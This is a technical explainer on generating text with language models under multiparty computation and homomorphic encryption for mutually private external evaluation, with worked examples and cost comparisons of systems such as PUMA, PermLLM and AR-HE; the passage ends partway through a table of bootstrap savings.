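# Generating long outputs and running interactive tests under secure computation

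## Text generation and secure computation: the basics

Secure computation is a group of cryptographic methods for computing on inputs that stay hidden from the parties doing the computing. Two of these methods matter for language models. In multiparty computation (MPC), two or more parties compute a result together by exchanging messages, and each sees only random-looking pieces of the data. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets one party compute on data it cannot read, and only the holder of a secret key can read the result. Most researchers study these methods for customers who want to use a cloud service while keeping their data private. The methods also suit outside testing of AI models, where each side has information it wants to keep from the other.

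A model's developer wants to keep its weights, the numbers produced by training, private, while an evaluator wants to do the same with its test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Weights are expensive to produce, and a thief could misuse them. A test loses its value once its questions reach the training data, and some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may be dangerous in themselves. At present, evaluators mostly send their questions to the developer's servers in readable form and rely on a promise that nobody will store them. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, cite a review in which 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, some 4.7 million samples in total. One remedy they proposed is MPC between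 the model's owner and the test's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a Google model on private prompts inside a hardware enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip. This takes much less computation than MPC but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

### How a transformer writes text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first uses an embedding table to replace each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers in this field still use for comparison, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer has two main parts.

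Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score the positions up to and including the current one, it takes the dot product of the current position's query with each of their keys and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with a mask that blanks out later positions. Each layer runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel.

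The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it (to 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small), applies the GeLU function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix that narrows it again. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. For both the attention and feed-forward layers, the model also adds the input back to the output and applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and rescales the result with learned weights.

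After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest way to choose the next token is to take the one with the highest logit. The usual alternative is to convert the logits to probabilities with a softmax and draw a token at random, with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. Either way, the model then looks up the chosen token's embedding, adds it to the end of the input and runs again.

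### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

In the first run, called prefill, the model processes text that is already known, such as the prompt, so it can handle all positions at once. Each later run is a decoding step that produces one new token. Because each step needs the token from the step before, the steps of one answer ordinarily cannot run in parallel, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

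No position attends to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token is added, and the model can store them in a KV cache. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of", three tokens long, and the model continues with "France" and then "is". The table shows how many positions the model must process and how many query-key scores it must compute in each run, for one head in one layer.

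| Run | Positions, no cache | Positions, with cache | Scores, no cache | Scores, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill on "The capital of" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Step that reads "France" | 4 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Step that reads "is" | 5 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 31 | 15 |

The saving is modest with five tokens. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the model would process 599,500 positions without a cache and 1,099 with one. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) gives the attention work at step t as on the order of t² without a cache and t with one. The work still grows with a cache because each new query must be compared with every stored key.

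### Secret sharing

Most MPC systems for neural networks use secret sharing. In a simplified example, whole numbers wrap around at 100, so 142 counts as 42 (real systems wrap at something like 2⁶⁴). To share the secret 42, its owner draws a random number, say 87, and gives it to one party, then gives 55 to the other, because 87 + 55 = 142. Either share alone is compatible with every possible secret.

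If the parties also hold 31 and 84, which are shares of 15, they can add the two secrets without sending a message. The first party adds 87 and 31 and gets 18. The second adds 55 and 84 and gets 39. These add up to 57, the correct sum. Multiplying by a number that both parties know works the same way. To multiply 42 by three, each party triples its share, which gives 61 and 65. These add up to 26, the last two digits of 3 × 42 = 126.

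Multiplying two secrets takes more work. The standard method uses a Beaver triple, three random numbers a, b and c with c = ab, which the parties hold in shared form before the real inputs arrive. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes this split between an offline phase, which prepares such material, and an online phase, which uses it. To multiply 42 by 15, suppose a = 30, b = 8 and c = 40 (240, wrapped). The parties reveal to each other the differences 42 − 30 = 12 and 15 − 8 = 7, which look random because a and b are random. Each can then compute its share of c + 12b + 7a + 84 locally. The total is 40 + 96 + 210 + 84 = 430, which wraps to 30, as does the true product, 630. The multiplication takes one round, meaning an exchange of messages in which the parties wait for each other, and one triple, which they must never use again. With fractions, which these systems store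 as scaled whole numbers, the parties also have to scale each product back down, and that usually takes further messages.

### Homomorphic encryption: slots, levels and bootstraps

CKKS is the homomorphic scheme that researchers use most for neural networks. It packs a whole vector into one ciphertext, with each number in its own slot, and offers three operations: slot-by-slot addition, slot-by-slot multiplication, and rotation, which shifts all the numbers by a fixed number of slots. The results are approximate, with a small error. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, fill 16,384 slots per ciphertext, so one homomorphic multiplication performs 16,384 ordinary ones. Combining numbers from different slots requires rotation. To add up all the numbers in a full ciphertext, the server rotates it by half its length and adds the rotated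 copy to the original, then repeats this on the sum with a quarter of the length, and so on, for fourteen steps.

A ciphertext has a limited number of levels, and each multiplication uses one. When the levels run out, the server must bootstrap the ciphertext, which refreshes it so that more multiplications can follow. In Kanpak and Unat's set-up, a bootstrap leaves 13 usable levels and takes about a thousand times as much computation as a multiplication. Much of the engineering in this field therefore aims to avoid bootstraps or to make each one refresh as much useful data as possible.

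### Why some layers cost more than others

The matrix products in a transformer need only additions and multiplications. Under HE, they take less computation when one factor is a weight, because the server knows the weights and can multiply a ciphertext by a plain number. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed HE operations on an A100 graphics processor. An addition took 0.07 milliseconds, a multiplication by plain numbers 0.36, a multiplication of two ciphertexts 2.65 and a rotation 2.32.

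Softmax, GeLU and LayerNorm involve exponentials, divisions and square roots, none of which CKKS offers, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, give a common method for the exponential, which is to raise (1 + x/2ᵏ) to the power 2ᵏ. They set k to 7 or 8, which takes seven or eight successive squarings. For division they describe Newton's method, which improves an estimate x of 1/a by computing x(2 − ax) and takes two successive multiplications per repetition. Softmax occurs in every layer, and eight squarings plus three Newton repetitions need 14 levels, one more than Kanpak and Unat's ciphertexts have after a bootstrap.

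With secret sharing, the obstacle is instead comparing numbers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GeLU with four simple pieces, two of them polynomials, and needs three comparisons to find which piece applies to a given number. A comparison depends on the leading digits of the secret, which a party cannot read from its own share. In the example above, the shares 87 and 55 are both larger than the secret, 42. Many systems therefore convert the shares into shares of the secret's individual bits and do the comparison on those, which requires extra rounds.

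How much this matters overall depends on the system. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, report that these nonlinear functions took more than 85% of the time in one MPC system from 2022 and around 60% in an HE-based one from the same year. Newer designs have shifted more of the time to matrix products. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, which ran the text-classification model BERT-base over a fast local network, the matrix products took about 173 of 180 seconds. Each product with a weight takes little work, but a transformer contains an enormous number of them.

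### Hybrid protocols

HE can compute large matrix products without any messages between the parties, but it handles comparisons poorly. Two-party secret sharing generally handles comparisons better but matrix products worse. When only the developer knows the weights, the parties cannot treat them as a constant known to both, so products with them require multiplication triples and heavy communication. Hybrid protocols therefore run matrix products under HE and nonlinear functions under MPC, converting between the two whenever they switch.

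Suppose the server holds an encryption of 42 and wants to convert it into shares. It adds a random mask, say 45, and sends the ciphertext to the client, which decrypts it and gets 87. The server keeps −45, which is 55 when numbers wrap at 100. These are the same shares of 42 as before, and neither party has seen the secret. To convert the shares back into a ciphertext, the client encrypts its share and the server adds its own. The resulting ciphertext is fresh, so Zhu and colleagues' system needs no bootstraps, but the client must stay online and respond several times per layer.

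### Who holds what

In the usual client-server arrangement, the evaluator is the client and the developer is the server. In Dong and colleagues' arrangement, both split their secrets among three servers that do the computing.

| | Client and server | Three servers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, in readable form | Shares on the servers |
| Prompts | Evaluator; developer receives ciphertexts or shares | Shares on the servers |
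| Secret decryption key (if the protocol uses HE) | Evaluator | None |
| Outputs | Evaluator | Evaluator, who combines the shares |

The three-server version splits each secret into three pieces and gives every server two of them. Each pair of pieces is then held by some server, so the servers can compute all the parts of a product locally, without a Beaver triple, and need only one exchange of messages to put the result back into shared form. However, any two servers that pool their pieces can read everything. The developer and evaluator can each run one server, but they must agree on someone to run the third, and each must trust that operator not to collude with the other side.

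Two features of the client-server arrangement suit evaluation poorly. First, protocols generally assume that both sides know the model's architecture, as *DegreeSpar* (2026) and most of its predecessors do, but Bucknall and colleagues list architecture among the things developers keep secret. Second, many systems have the client convert its tokens into embeddings before encrypting them, according to Lim and colleagues. The evaluator would then need the embedding table, which is part of the model's weights.

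Nearly all published figures assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see. That is a strong assumption when one party has a stake in the score. A developer holding the share 87 could change it to 88, and the evaluator would read 43 with no sign that anything was wrong. Some protocols withstand such cheating. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents one for three parties and reports online speeds comparable to those of semi-honest systems on models as large as GPT-2. But *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "performance collapse" when earlier protocols of this kind are applied to large models. These protocols protect against cheating during the computation, but a separate check is needed to establish that the developer entered the same weights it sells to customers.

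### From one pass to a long answer

A typical paper in this field reports the time for one forward pass, often over a prompt of 128 tokens. Multiplying that time by the length of an answer overestimates how long the answer takes to generate, and dividing it by 128 first underestimates it. In Kanpak and Unat's system, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each later token took 544, on GPT-2 small. The division fails because the prompt's tokens share the work. Zhang and colleagues point out that layouts which fill a ciphertext's slots with many tokens leave most slots empty when a single token comes through, but the server still has to process the whole ciphertext. The time spent waiting on communication rounds doesn't shrink with the amount of data either. If a pass needs a thousand rounds, each decoding step also needs about a thousand, and they can start only when the previous step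 has finished.

The context also grows with each step, so later steps attend to more tokens than earlier ones. A cache limits this extra work in ordinary serving, but Yu and Li (2026) found in *Cachemir* that existing HE systems could not use one effectively because their data layouts did not suit it.

Unlike a single pass, generation requires choosing a token at each step and feeding its embedding back into the model. One solution is to send the encrypted logits to the evaluator at every step. The evaluator decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts its embedding and sends it back, and so has to stay online for the entire answer. The other is to choose the token under encryption. Lim and colleagues still described fully private generation under HE as an open challenge in their 2026 tutorial, but Kanpak and Unat ran the complete loop in October of that year. Their server computes an encrypted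 one-hot vector, which is 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, and multiplies it by the whole embedding table. The server has to process every vocabulary entry to fetch one embedding, because skipping an entry would reveal that its token was not chosen.

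## One token under multiparty computation

Dong and colleagues describe every operation in PUMA, their 2023 three-server system, in enough detail to follow a single decoding step. Suppose GPT-2 small runs under their protocols, a KV cache already holds the keys and values of earlier tokens as secret shares, and the model reads one new token.

### One layer, operation by operation

The servers hold the token's number only as shares, so they cannot look up its embedding directly. Instead, they test whether it equals each token number in the vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. The results form a shared one-hot vector, which the servers multiply by the shared embedding table. The tests run in parallel, so a larger vocabulary adds traffic but almost no delay.

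LayerNorm comes next. Each server can compute its share of the mean without exchanging messages, because a mean is a sum multiplied by a known number. The servers must exchange messages to square the 768 differences from the mean, but each can add up its shares of the squares alone. The inverse square root is the slow part, but the servers need only one per token and then multiply all 768 differences by it.

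Computing the query, key and value takes about 1.8 million multiplications but little traffic, because each server adds up its parts of all the products for an output before sending a single number to its neighbour. With 2,304 outputs, three servers and 8 bytes per number, this comes to about 55 kilobytes, not counting the messages for scaling the products back down. The servers then compare the new query with every stored key, which gives one score per earlier token in each of the twelve heads.

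Dong and colleagues compute the softmax of these scores as follows:

1. The servers find the largest score by repeated comparison.
2. They subtract it from every score, which is local and leaves no positive exponents.
3. They compare each result with −14 and replace the exponential by zero below that point, because e⁻¹⁴ is smaller than the smallest fraction their number format can hold.
4. They approximate the other exponentials as (1 + x/32)³², which takes five successive squarings.
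5. They add up the results locally, compute one reciprocal, and multiply every exponential by it. A division for each score would take far more work.

The weighted average of the values and the projection that follows are matrix products with 768 outputs each. The parties add the layer's input back locally. They then compute another LayerNorm and the feed-forward layer, which applies GeLU to 3,072 numbers.

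PUMA approximates GeLU in four pieces: zero below −4, a cubic polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a degree-six polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and x itself above 3. The servers compute all four, because skipping any would reveal roughly how large x is, and multiply each by a secret bit that is 1 for the piece that applies and 0 for the others. The approximation is off by at most about 0.014. One more matrix product completes the layer.

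### Rounds and bytes

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures these operations for PUMA, the older MPCFormer and its own system. MPCFormer runs on CrypTen, a 2021 framework in which two parties compute and a third supplies correlated randomness, the related random values that secret-shared multiplication uses up. The times below are for a link with a bandwidth of 1 Gbps and a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the time a message takes to reach the other party and an answer to return. The figures for PUMA's rounds and traffic are approximate.

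| Operation | System | Rounds | Megabytes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU on 1,000 numbers | PUMA | 200 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| GeLU on 100,000 numbers | PUMA | 200 | 170 | 1.69 |
| LayerNorm on 1,000 numbers | PUMA | 190 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Largest of 1,000 numbers | MPCFormer | 101 | 1.24 | 2.11 |
| Largest of 1,000 numbers | PUMA | 1,700 | 0.8 | 3.29 |
| Largest of 100,000 numbers | PUMA | 2,500 | 80 | 6.23 |
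| One layer of width 4,096 | MPCFormer | 53 | 3,074 | 26.15 |
| One layer of width 4,096 | PUMA | 1,500 | 33 | 11.45 |
| One layer of width 4,096 | PermLLM | 20 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

PUMA uses about 1,700 bytes of communication to compute one GeLU. It uses 24 bytes for each output of a matrix product before rescaling, however many multiplications went into that output. The nonlinear functions therefore account for most of the traffic, although the matrix products account for most of the arithmetic. Computing a hundred times as many GeLUs takes a hundred times the traffic but no more rounds, because they all run at once. Finding a maximum works like a knockout tournament, so each doubling of the list adds another level of comparisons, which takes more rounds.

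MPCFormer has few rounds but a huge amount of traffic, which the number of weights explains. A standard layer of width 4,096 contains 12 × 4,096² weights, about 201 million. In an ordinary Beaver multiplication, the parties reveal both factors in masked form. If each of the two parties sends 8 bytes per weight, the total is 3,072 mebibytes, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues measured. (They label the column "Mb", but this match and their transfer times fit only bytes, not bits.) The weights never change, so sending them again for every token is unnecessary, and Zheng and colleagues' system sends them once.

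PUMA's count of 1,500 rounds per layer must include messages that travel at the same time. If each round had to wait 10 milliseconds for the one before, a layer would take at least 15 seconds, but it took 11.45, most of which was computing. The delay added by the slower link allows for a few hundred successive round trips at most. That increase in seconds is a better guide to waiting time than the reported number of rounds.

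### Why softmax takes over

With a cache, only the attention work grows with the length of the conversation. Under MPC, each additional attention score needs about two comparisons and five squarings.

In PUMA's measurements, communication grows faster than the number of tokens. One pass of BERT-base, which has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as GPT-2 small, took 4.9 GB for 64 tokens, 10.8 GB for 128 and 26.0 GB for 256. A formula of 68 MB per token plus 0.123 MB per pair of tokens matches all three figures to within about 2%. Most of the 68 MB comes from GeLU, because each token requires 3,072 GeLUs in each of twelve layers, and at 1,700 bytes each these total 63 MB. The amount per pair covers the attention scores, at roughly 860 bytes each.

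On these numbers, a cached decoding step would send 68 MB plus 0.123 MB of attention traffic for every token in the context. Attention would make up half the traffic at about 550 tokens and almost two thirds at 1,000. In a model of the same shape with 8,000 tokens of context, it would make up 94% of about a gigabyte. These figures are extrapolated from short inputs, but the growth follows directly from the number of attention scores. Dropping old tokens from the cache would limit the growth but could make the answer worse.

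### Comparisons with prepared keys

Function secret sharing (FSS) removes most of the messages needed for a comparison. Suppose again that numbers wrap around at 100, and the parties want to know whether a secret x is below 50. Before the computation, a dealer picks a random mask, say 45. The parties then reveal x + 45, which is 87 if x is 42. With this mask, x is below 50 exactly when the revealed number lies between 45 and 94. The dealer has already hidden that interval in two keys, one for each party, and neither key reveals it alone. Each party applies its key to 87 on its own machine and gets a share of the answer.

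Gupta and colleagues built SIGMA on this method in 2024 and ran it on graphics processors (GPUs). *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that a pass took 23 seconds and 12 GB of traffic for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 38 seconds and 19 GB for one with 13 billion. Those figures leave out the keys, which can be used only once and total hundreds of gigabytes per pass.

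*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduces each nonlinear function to two key evaluations. One returns the results of all the comparisons the function needs, and the other looks up the coefficients of the right polynomial. On BERT and GPT-style models, it was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA and sent 9% to 16% less data online. By default it treats the model's weights as public, which no developer in a mutual privacy arrangement could accept. It also works with secret-shared weights, but the matrix products would then take longer and the speed-up would apply to a smaller share of the total time.

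### Measured systems

The table gives figures for single tokens or single passes. Results from before 2025 are historical, although several later papers still use them as baselines. A dash means the headline results do not include that value.

| System | Model and prompt | Parties | Hardware | Network | Seconds | GB | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer on CrypTen, 2023 (history) | GPT-2 small, 32 tokens | 2 and a helper | CPU | 5 Gbps, 1 ms | 34.9 | 5.0 | First token |
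| PUMA, 2023 (history) | GPT-2 small, 32 tokens | 3 | CPU | 5 Gbps, 1 ms | 15.5 | 3.8 | First token |
| PUMA, 2023 (history) | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 3 | CPU | Local, 0.1 ms | 200 | 1.8 | First token |
| PermLLM, 2024 (history) | ChatGLM-6B, 6 to 62 tokens | 2 and a helper | GPU | 1 Gbps, 10 ms | 3 | 0.02 | Later token, online only, shuffled values revealed |
| SIGMA, 2024 (history) | 7B, – | 2 and a dealer | GPU | Local | 23 | 12 | One pass, online only |
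| SIGMA, 2024 (history) | 13B, – | 2 and a dealer | GPU | Local | 38 | 19 | One pass, online only |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | 7B, – | 2 | CPU | – | 832 | 5.6 | One token, everything included |
| EncFormer, 2026 | GPT-2 and BERT, – | 2 | GPU | – | 2.1 times faster than BumbleBee | 2.6 times less than BumbleBee | Average over tests; traffic online only |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | BERT and GPT-style, – | 2 and a dealer | GPU | – | 1.24–1.50 times faster than SIGMA | 9–16% less than SIGMA | Preprocessing reported separately |

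Dong and colleagues measured the MPCFormer figures in this table themselves, without the simplified functions that make MPCFormer faster but require retraining the model. BumbleBee, by Lu and colleagues, is a two-party hybrid of HE and MPC. EncFormer, by Zhu and colleagues, also combines HE and MPC.

The 36-fold gap between SIGMA's 23 seconds and BumbleBee's 832 doesn't isolate the difference between the protocols, because the two were measured under very different conditions. SIGMA runs on GPUs and relies on a dealer whom both sides trust not to collude, while BumbleBee runs on CPUs and involves only the two parties. SIGMA's figure also excludes the time needed to put the keys in place, whereas BumbleBee's includes all preparation. An evaluator who generates many tokens in sequence has to count that preparation, because every token uses up fresh material, and preparing it overnight doesn't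 reduce the total work.

Speed also depends heavily on the network. SIGMA needs more than 4 Gbps on average to send 12 GB in 23 seconds. Over a 1 Gbps link, the transfer alone would take 96 seconds. PUMA's LLaMA-7B test had a round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds, which is possible only between machines in the same building or nearby.

Whether a figure describes the first token or a later one matters just as much. The first token includes prefill over the whole prompt. A later token should take less work than the first if the system has a cache, and more if it doesn't. A figure reported for "one pass" without the input length could describe either the first token or a later one.

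Das and colleagues found these problems throughout the field when they audited 62 systems. Eleven papers reported figures for the online phase only, 42 for the whole computation, and nine for something narrower. Of 1,891 possible pairs of systems, they judged one directly comparable, and only because one system's developers had rebuilt the other. They also found that by July 2026 no conventional system had run a model larger than SIGMA's, which had 13 billion parameters. They projected that one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model under SIGMA would take about 115 seconds and 58 GB online.

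### PUMA's second token

The LLaMA-7B results in PUMA's paper show how much a missing cache can cost.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122.0 | 0.907 |
| 8 | 1 | 200.5 | 1.794 |
| 8 | 2 | 364.5 | 3.857 |

Four more input tokens added 0.887 GB, or 0.222 GB each, which leaves about 0.02 GB for work that doesn't depend on length. With a cache, the second output token should therefore have added about 0.24 GB, since the model had only one new token to process, but it added 2.063 GB.

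If the servers instead ran the model again on all nine tokens, the expected figure is 9 × 0.222 + 0.02, or 2.02 GB, which is within 3% of the measured one. The times fit less closely. Each input token added about 20 seconds, so processing nine again should take at least 177 seconds, but the second output token took 164. Processing only the new token should have taken between 20 and 63 seconds, depending on whether the fixed start-up time recurs. The paper's description of its method includes no cache, so recomputation is by far the most likely explanation, although Dong and colleagues do not say so.

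For two tokens this hardly matters. For an answer of 100 tokens after the same eight-token prompt, a system without a cache would process 5,750 positions and send about 1,280 GB, compared with 107 positions and about 26 GB with a cache. Both data estimates leave out the extra communication that attention needs as the sequence gets longer.

This also affects Das and colleagues' projections. They took the difference between the last two rows, 164 seconds and 2.1 GB, as what PUMA needs to generate one token without prefill, and scaled it up to 27 minutes and 21 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. If the servers recomputed the prefix, the difference covers the work for nine tokens. In that case, the projection is much too high for a system with a cache and too low for one that recomputes a prompt of realistic length.

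### Three seconds per token

Zheng and colleagues reported about 3 seconds per token for ChatGLM-6B, a model with more than 6 billion parameters, over a simulated link between two cities a few hundred kilometres apart. PUMA had needed minutes on a local network. Part of the gain comes from revealing masked values only once if they don't change. The parties reveal the masked weights during a preparation phase, and each masked key or value when it first enters the cache. In tests with prompts of 6 to 62 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, the time per token stayed constant after the first token.

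The larger gain comes from computing nonlinear functions in plaintext on shuffled numbers. Suppose the parties hold shares of 3, −1 and 2 and need the GeLU of each. The developer picks a secret order, and the parties run a protocol that reveals the values to the evaluator in that order, perhaps 2, 3, −1. The evaluator computes GeLU on an ordinary processor, without approximation, and the parties undo the shuffle on fresh shares of the results. This takes three messages for any function applied to each number separately. Softmax and LayerNorm need all the numbers in a row together, so the developer shuffles the numbers within each row and then the rows themselves. The evaluator also sees the final logits only in shuffled order when it picks the next token.

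Almost all of the three seconds is spent waiting for messages to cross the network, so faster processors would barely help. ChatGLM-6B has 28 layers, and with 20 rounds per layer a token needs 560 rounds. The measured times fit if each round is a message in one direction, which takes 5 milliseconds on this link. The rounds then take 2.8 seconds, and sending 20 MB at 1 Gbps adds 0.16 seconds. On a slower link, with a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 100 Mbps, the same calculation gives 7.2 seconds, and Zheng and colleagues measured about 7.

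Preparation is again separate, with a third party that must not collude with either side generating the multiplication triples and the material for the shuffles in advance. Zheng and colleagues also share ordinary decimal numbers, which GPUs handle well, instead of whole numbers that wrap around. A mask for a decimal number cannot be perfectly uniform. Their masks are about 100 times as large as the values they hide, so a share reveals a little about the secret, whereas a standard share reveals nothing.

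### What shuffled values give away

Zheng and colleagues argue that the method is safe because a vector of 4,096 numbers has more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders, far too many to try. However, an attacker may not need to find the order.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, reconstructed prompts from a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers. An attacker who has the model's weights runs it on every possible first token and keeps the one whose hidden state matches an observed vector. The attacker then tries every possible second token after that one, and so on. The work grows with prompt length times vocabulary size, because a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. With a language model choosing likely tokens to try first, the attack needed about 100 attempts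 per position and took around two minutes for a 50-token prompt.

Shuffling barely slows this attack. The attacker compares two vectors whose numbers are in unknown orders by sorting both. If rows are shuffled, it looks for a match in any row it has not yet used. The attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts exactly, depending on the layer, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of shuffle that PermLLM uses for softmax and LayerNorm.

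Thomas and colleagues conclude that PermLLM is insecure because any party that receives the shuffled values can run the attack. Zheng and colleagues had already argued in their own defence that the risk depends on who receives them. In PermLLM the values go to the user, who wrote the prompt and lacks the weights. In an evaluation the user is the evaluator, who would learn nothing new from reconstructing its own questions. Reversing the roles would be a serious mistake, because a developer with both the weights and the shuffled values could read the test.

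As designed, PermLLM mainly puts the weights at risk. The evaluator can send any prompt and see the exact numbers inside every layer, but in an unknown order. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show why the choice of prompt matters. If a prompt repeats one token, the rows of its data are identical, and shuffling identical rows changes nothing. They sent a start token followed by one repeated token through PermLLM's shuffle, then sorted the numbers in each row. This left only as many possible arrangements as there were rows, instead of the astronomical number assumed in the security argument.

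Yi and colleagues turned this weakness into a complete attack only on KV-Cloak, a scheme for protecting stored caches. They recovered every token of 3,000 user prompts, but not the order of the tokens within each cache block. In a test on 602 of the prompts, a language model then arranged the tokens into readable text close in meaning to the originals. Neither Yi and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues extracted weights from PermLLM, but Das and colleagues list weight recovery among the attacks published against shuffling defences in 2026, so a developer has reason to worry about it.

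Some defenders had tested their schemes before these attacks appeared. *CENTAUR* (2024), which also shuffles values, reported that one existing attack recovered over 90% of the private data from unshuffled intermediate results. In its tests, shuffled results resisted all three attacks, but these did not include the token-by-token search, which Thomas and colleagues say also applies to CENTAUR. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability that Yi and colleagues reported to them.

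Other ways of hiding the values have not worked much better. The later version of Thomas and colleagues' paper, *Hidden No More*, extends the attack to defences that add noise. It also proposes a replacement, Cascade, which splits the prompt's tokens among several machines, and reports that Cascade is safe against the paper's own attack. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested four practical defences against reconstruction from internal states and found that none prevented it completely.

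## One token under homomorphic encryption

With HE, the developer's server can compute a whole token without exchanging messages with the evaluator, so network delay hardly matters. The server spends most of its time on bootstraps, which restore a ciphertext's levels. Kanpak and Unat measured 0.368 seconds for one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. Their system, AR-HE, needs 1,072 bootstraps to generate one token with GPT-2 small, which take about 395 of the 544 seconds spent on the token.

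### How a layer uses up its levels

In AR-HE, a bootstrap leaves 13 levels. Matrix products with weights use few of them, and the nonlinear functions use the rest. The matrix products need few levels because all the multiplications in a long sum happen in parallel and count as one level.

PUMA starts its softmax by finding the largest score, which takes many comparisons, and comparisons are slow under HE. Most recent HE systems avoid this step by shrinking the scores first and undoing the shrinking afterwards. Suppose a head has two scores, 0 and 2. The server halves them to 0 and 1 and computes their exponentials, 1 and 2.718. It squares these to get 1 and 7.389, then divides both by their sum. The results, 0.119 and 0.881, are exactly the softmax of 0 and 2. Real scores cover a wider range, so AR-HE shrinks them further and repeats the squaring and dividing five times.

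The exponential takes nine levels, and the mask that blanks out later positions takes another. Each ciphertext of scores therefore needs eight bootstraps in every layer: one before the exponential, one before the first division, one in each of the five rounds and one before the product with the values. The divisions need additional bootstraps because the server computes each reciprocal by repeated multiplication.

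GELU needs even more bootstraps. AR-HE approximates it with a polynomial of degree 47, which takes one bootstrap before the calculation, eight during it and one after. It splits the feed-forward layer's 3,072 numbers into four pieces and bootstraps each separately, so GELU takes 40 bootstraps per layer and 480 over the twelve layers, almost half of the token's total.

### Why most slots are empty

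A decoding step processes only one new token, whose 768 numbers in GPT-2 small fill less than 5% of a ciphertext's 16,384 slots. A bootstrap still takes as long as it would for a full ciphertext. The server can fill the empty slots with copies, which lets it compare one query with several stored keys at once, but in most operations the copies only repeat the same computation. Softmax's divisions are the extreme case, because each of the twelve heads has only one sum to divide by. Those twelve numbers go through a long series of multiplications and bootstraps in a ciphertext with room for thousands.

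Cachemir, the CKKS system with a KV cache, arranges the data so that matrix products make better use of the slots. This leaves the nonlinear functions as the bottleneck. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) broke down Cachemir's decoding time on three models in *ROSETTA* and found that nonlinear functions took more than 70% of it. Matrix products took nearly all the time in EncFormer, but there the model processed a whole input at once and the parties computed the nonlinear functions together under MPC.

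### AR-HE's bootstrap formula

AR-HE runs the complete generation loop under encryption, so the evaluator can go offline after sending the prompt. One rule determines where the bootstraps go. Every stage of the calculation requires a certain number of levels, and the server bootstraps a ciphertext before a stage only if it has fewer levels left than that. A ciphertext with six levels left needs a bootstrap before the nine-level exponential, for instance, but can go straight into a stage that takes four. The number of levels left depends on the model's architecture, the data layout, the context length and the step number, but never on the encrypted text. Kanpak and Unat can therefore calculate the number of bootstraps before a run starts:

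B(n) = sCn + cC + k

Here n is the number of tokens in the context and C is the number of ciphertexts that hold them. The constants s, c and k depend on the model. In GPT-2 small, s is 96, because the attention scores take eight bootstraps in each of twelve layers. c is 731 and covers the other work in the layers, and k is 54 and covers the work done once per step, such as computing the logits and selecting a token.

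One ciphertext holds 16 positions of GPT-2 small, so a context of 33 tokens needs three. Without a cache or any other optimisation, the formula gives 96 × 3 × 33 = 9,504 bootstraps for attention, 731 × 3 = 2,193 for the rest of the layers, and 54 more. The total is 11,751, exactly as measured. (Kanpak and Unat derived the formula from a smaller model, and their first prediction was three too low because GPT-2's larger vocabulary adds three bootstraps to token selection. The constants here include them.)

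The same arithmetic explains each saving. Each row of the table adds an optimisation to the row above, and the times are for one H100.

| Optimisation | Attention | Rest of the layers | Once per step | Total bootstraps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,504 | 2,193 | 54 | 11,751 | 4,715 |
| Skip useless work | 7,776 | 2,193 | 54 | 10,023 | 4,059 |
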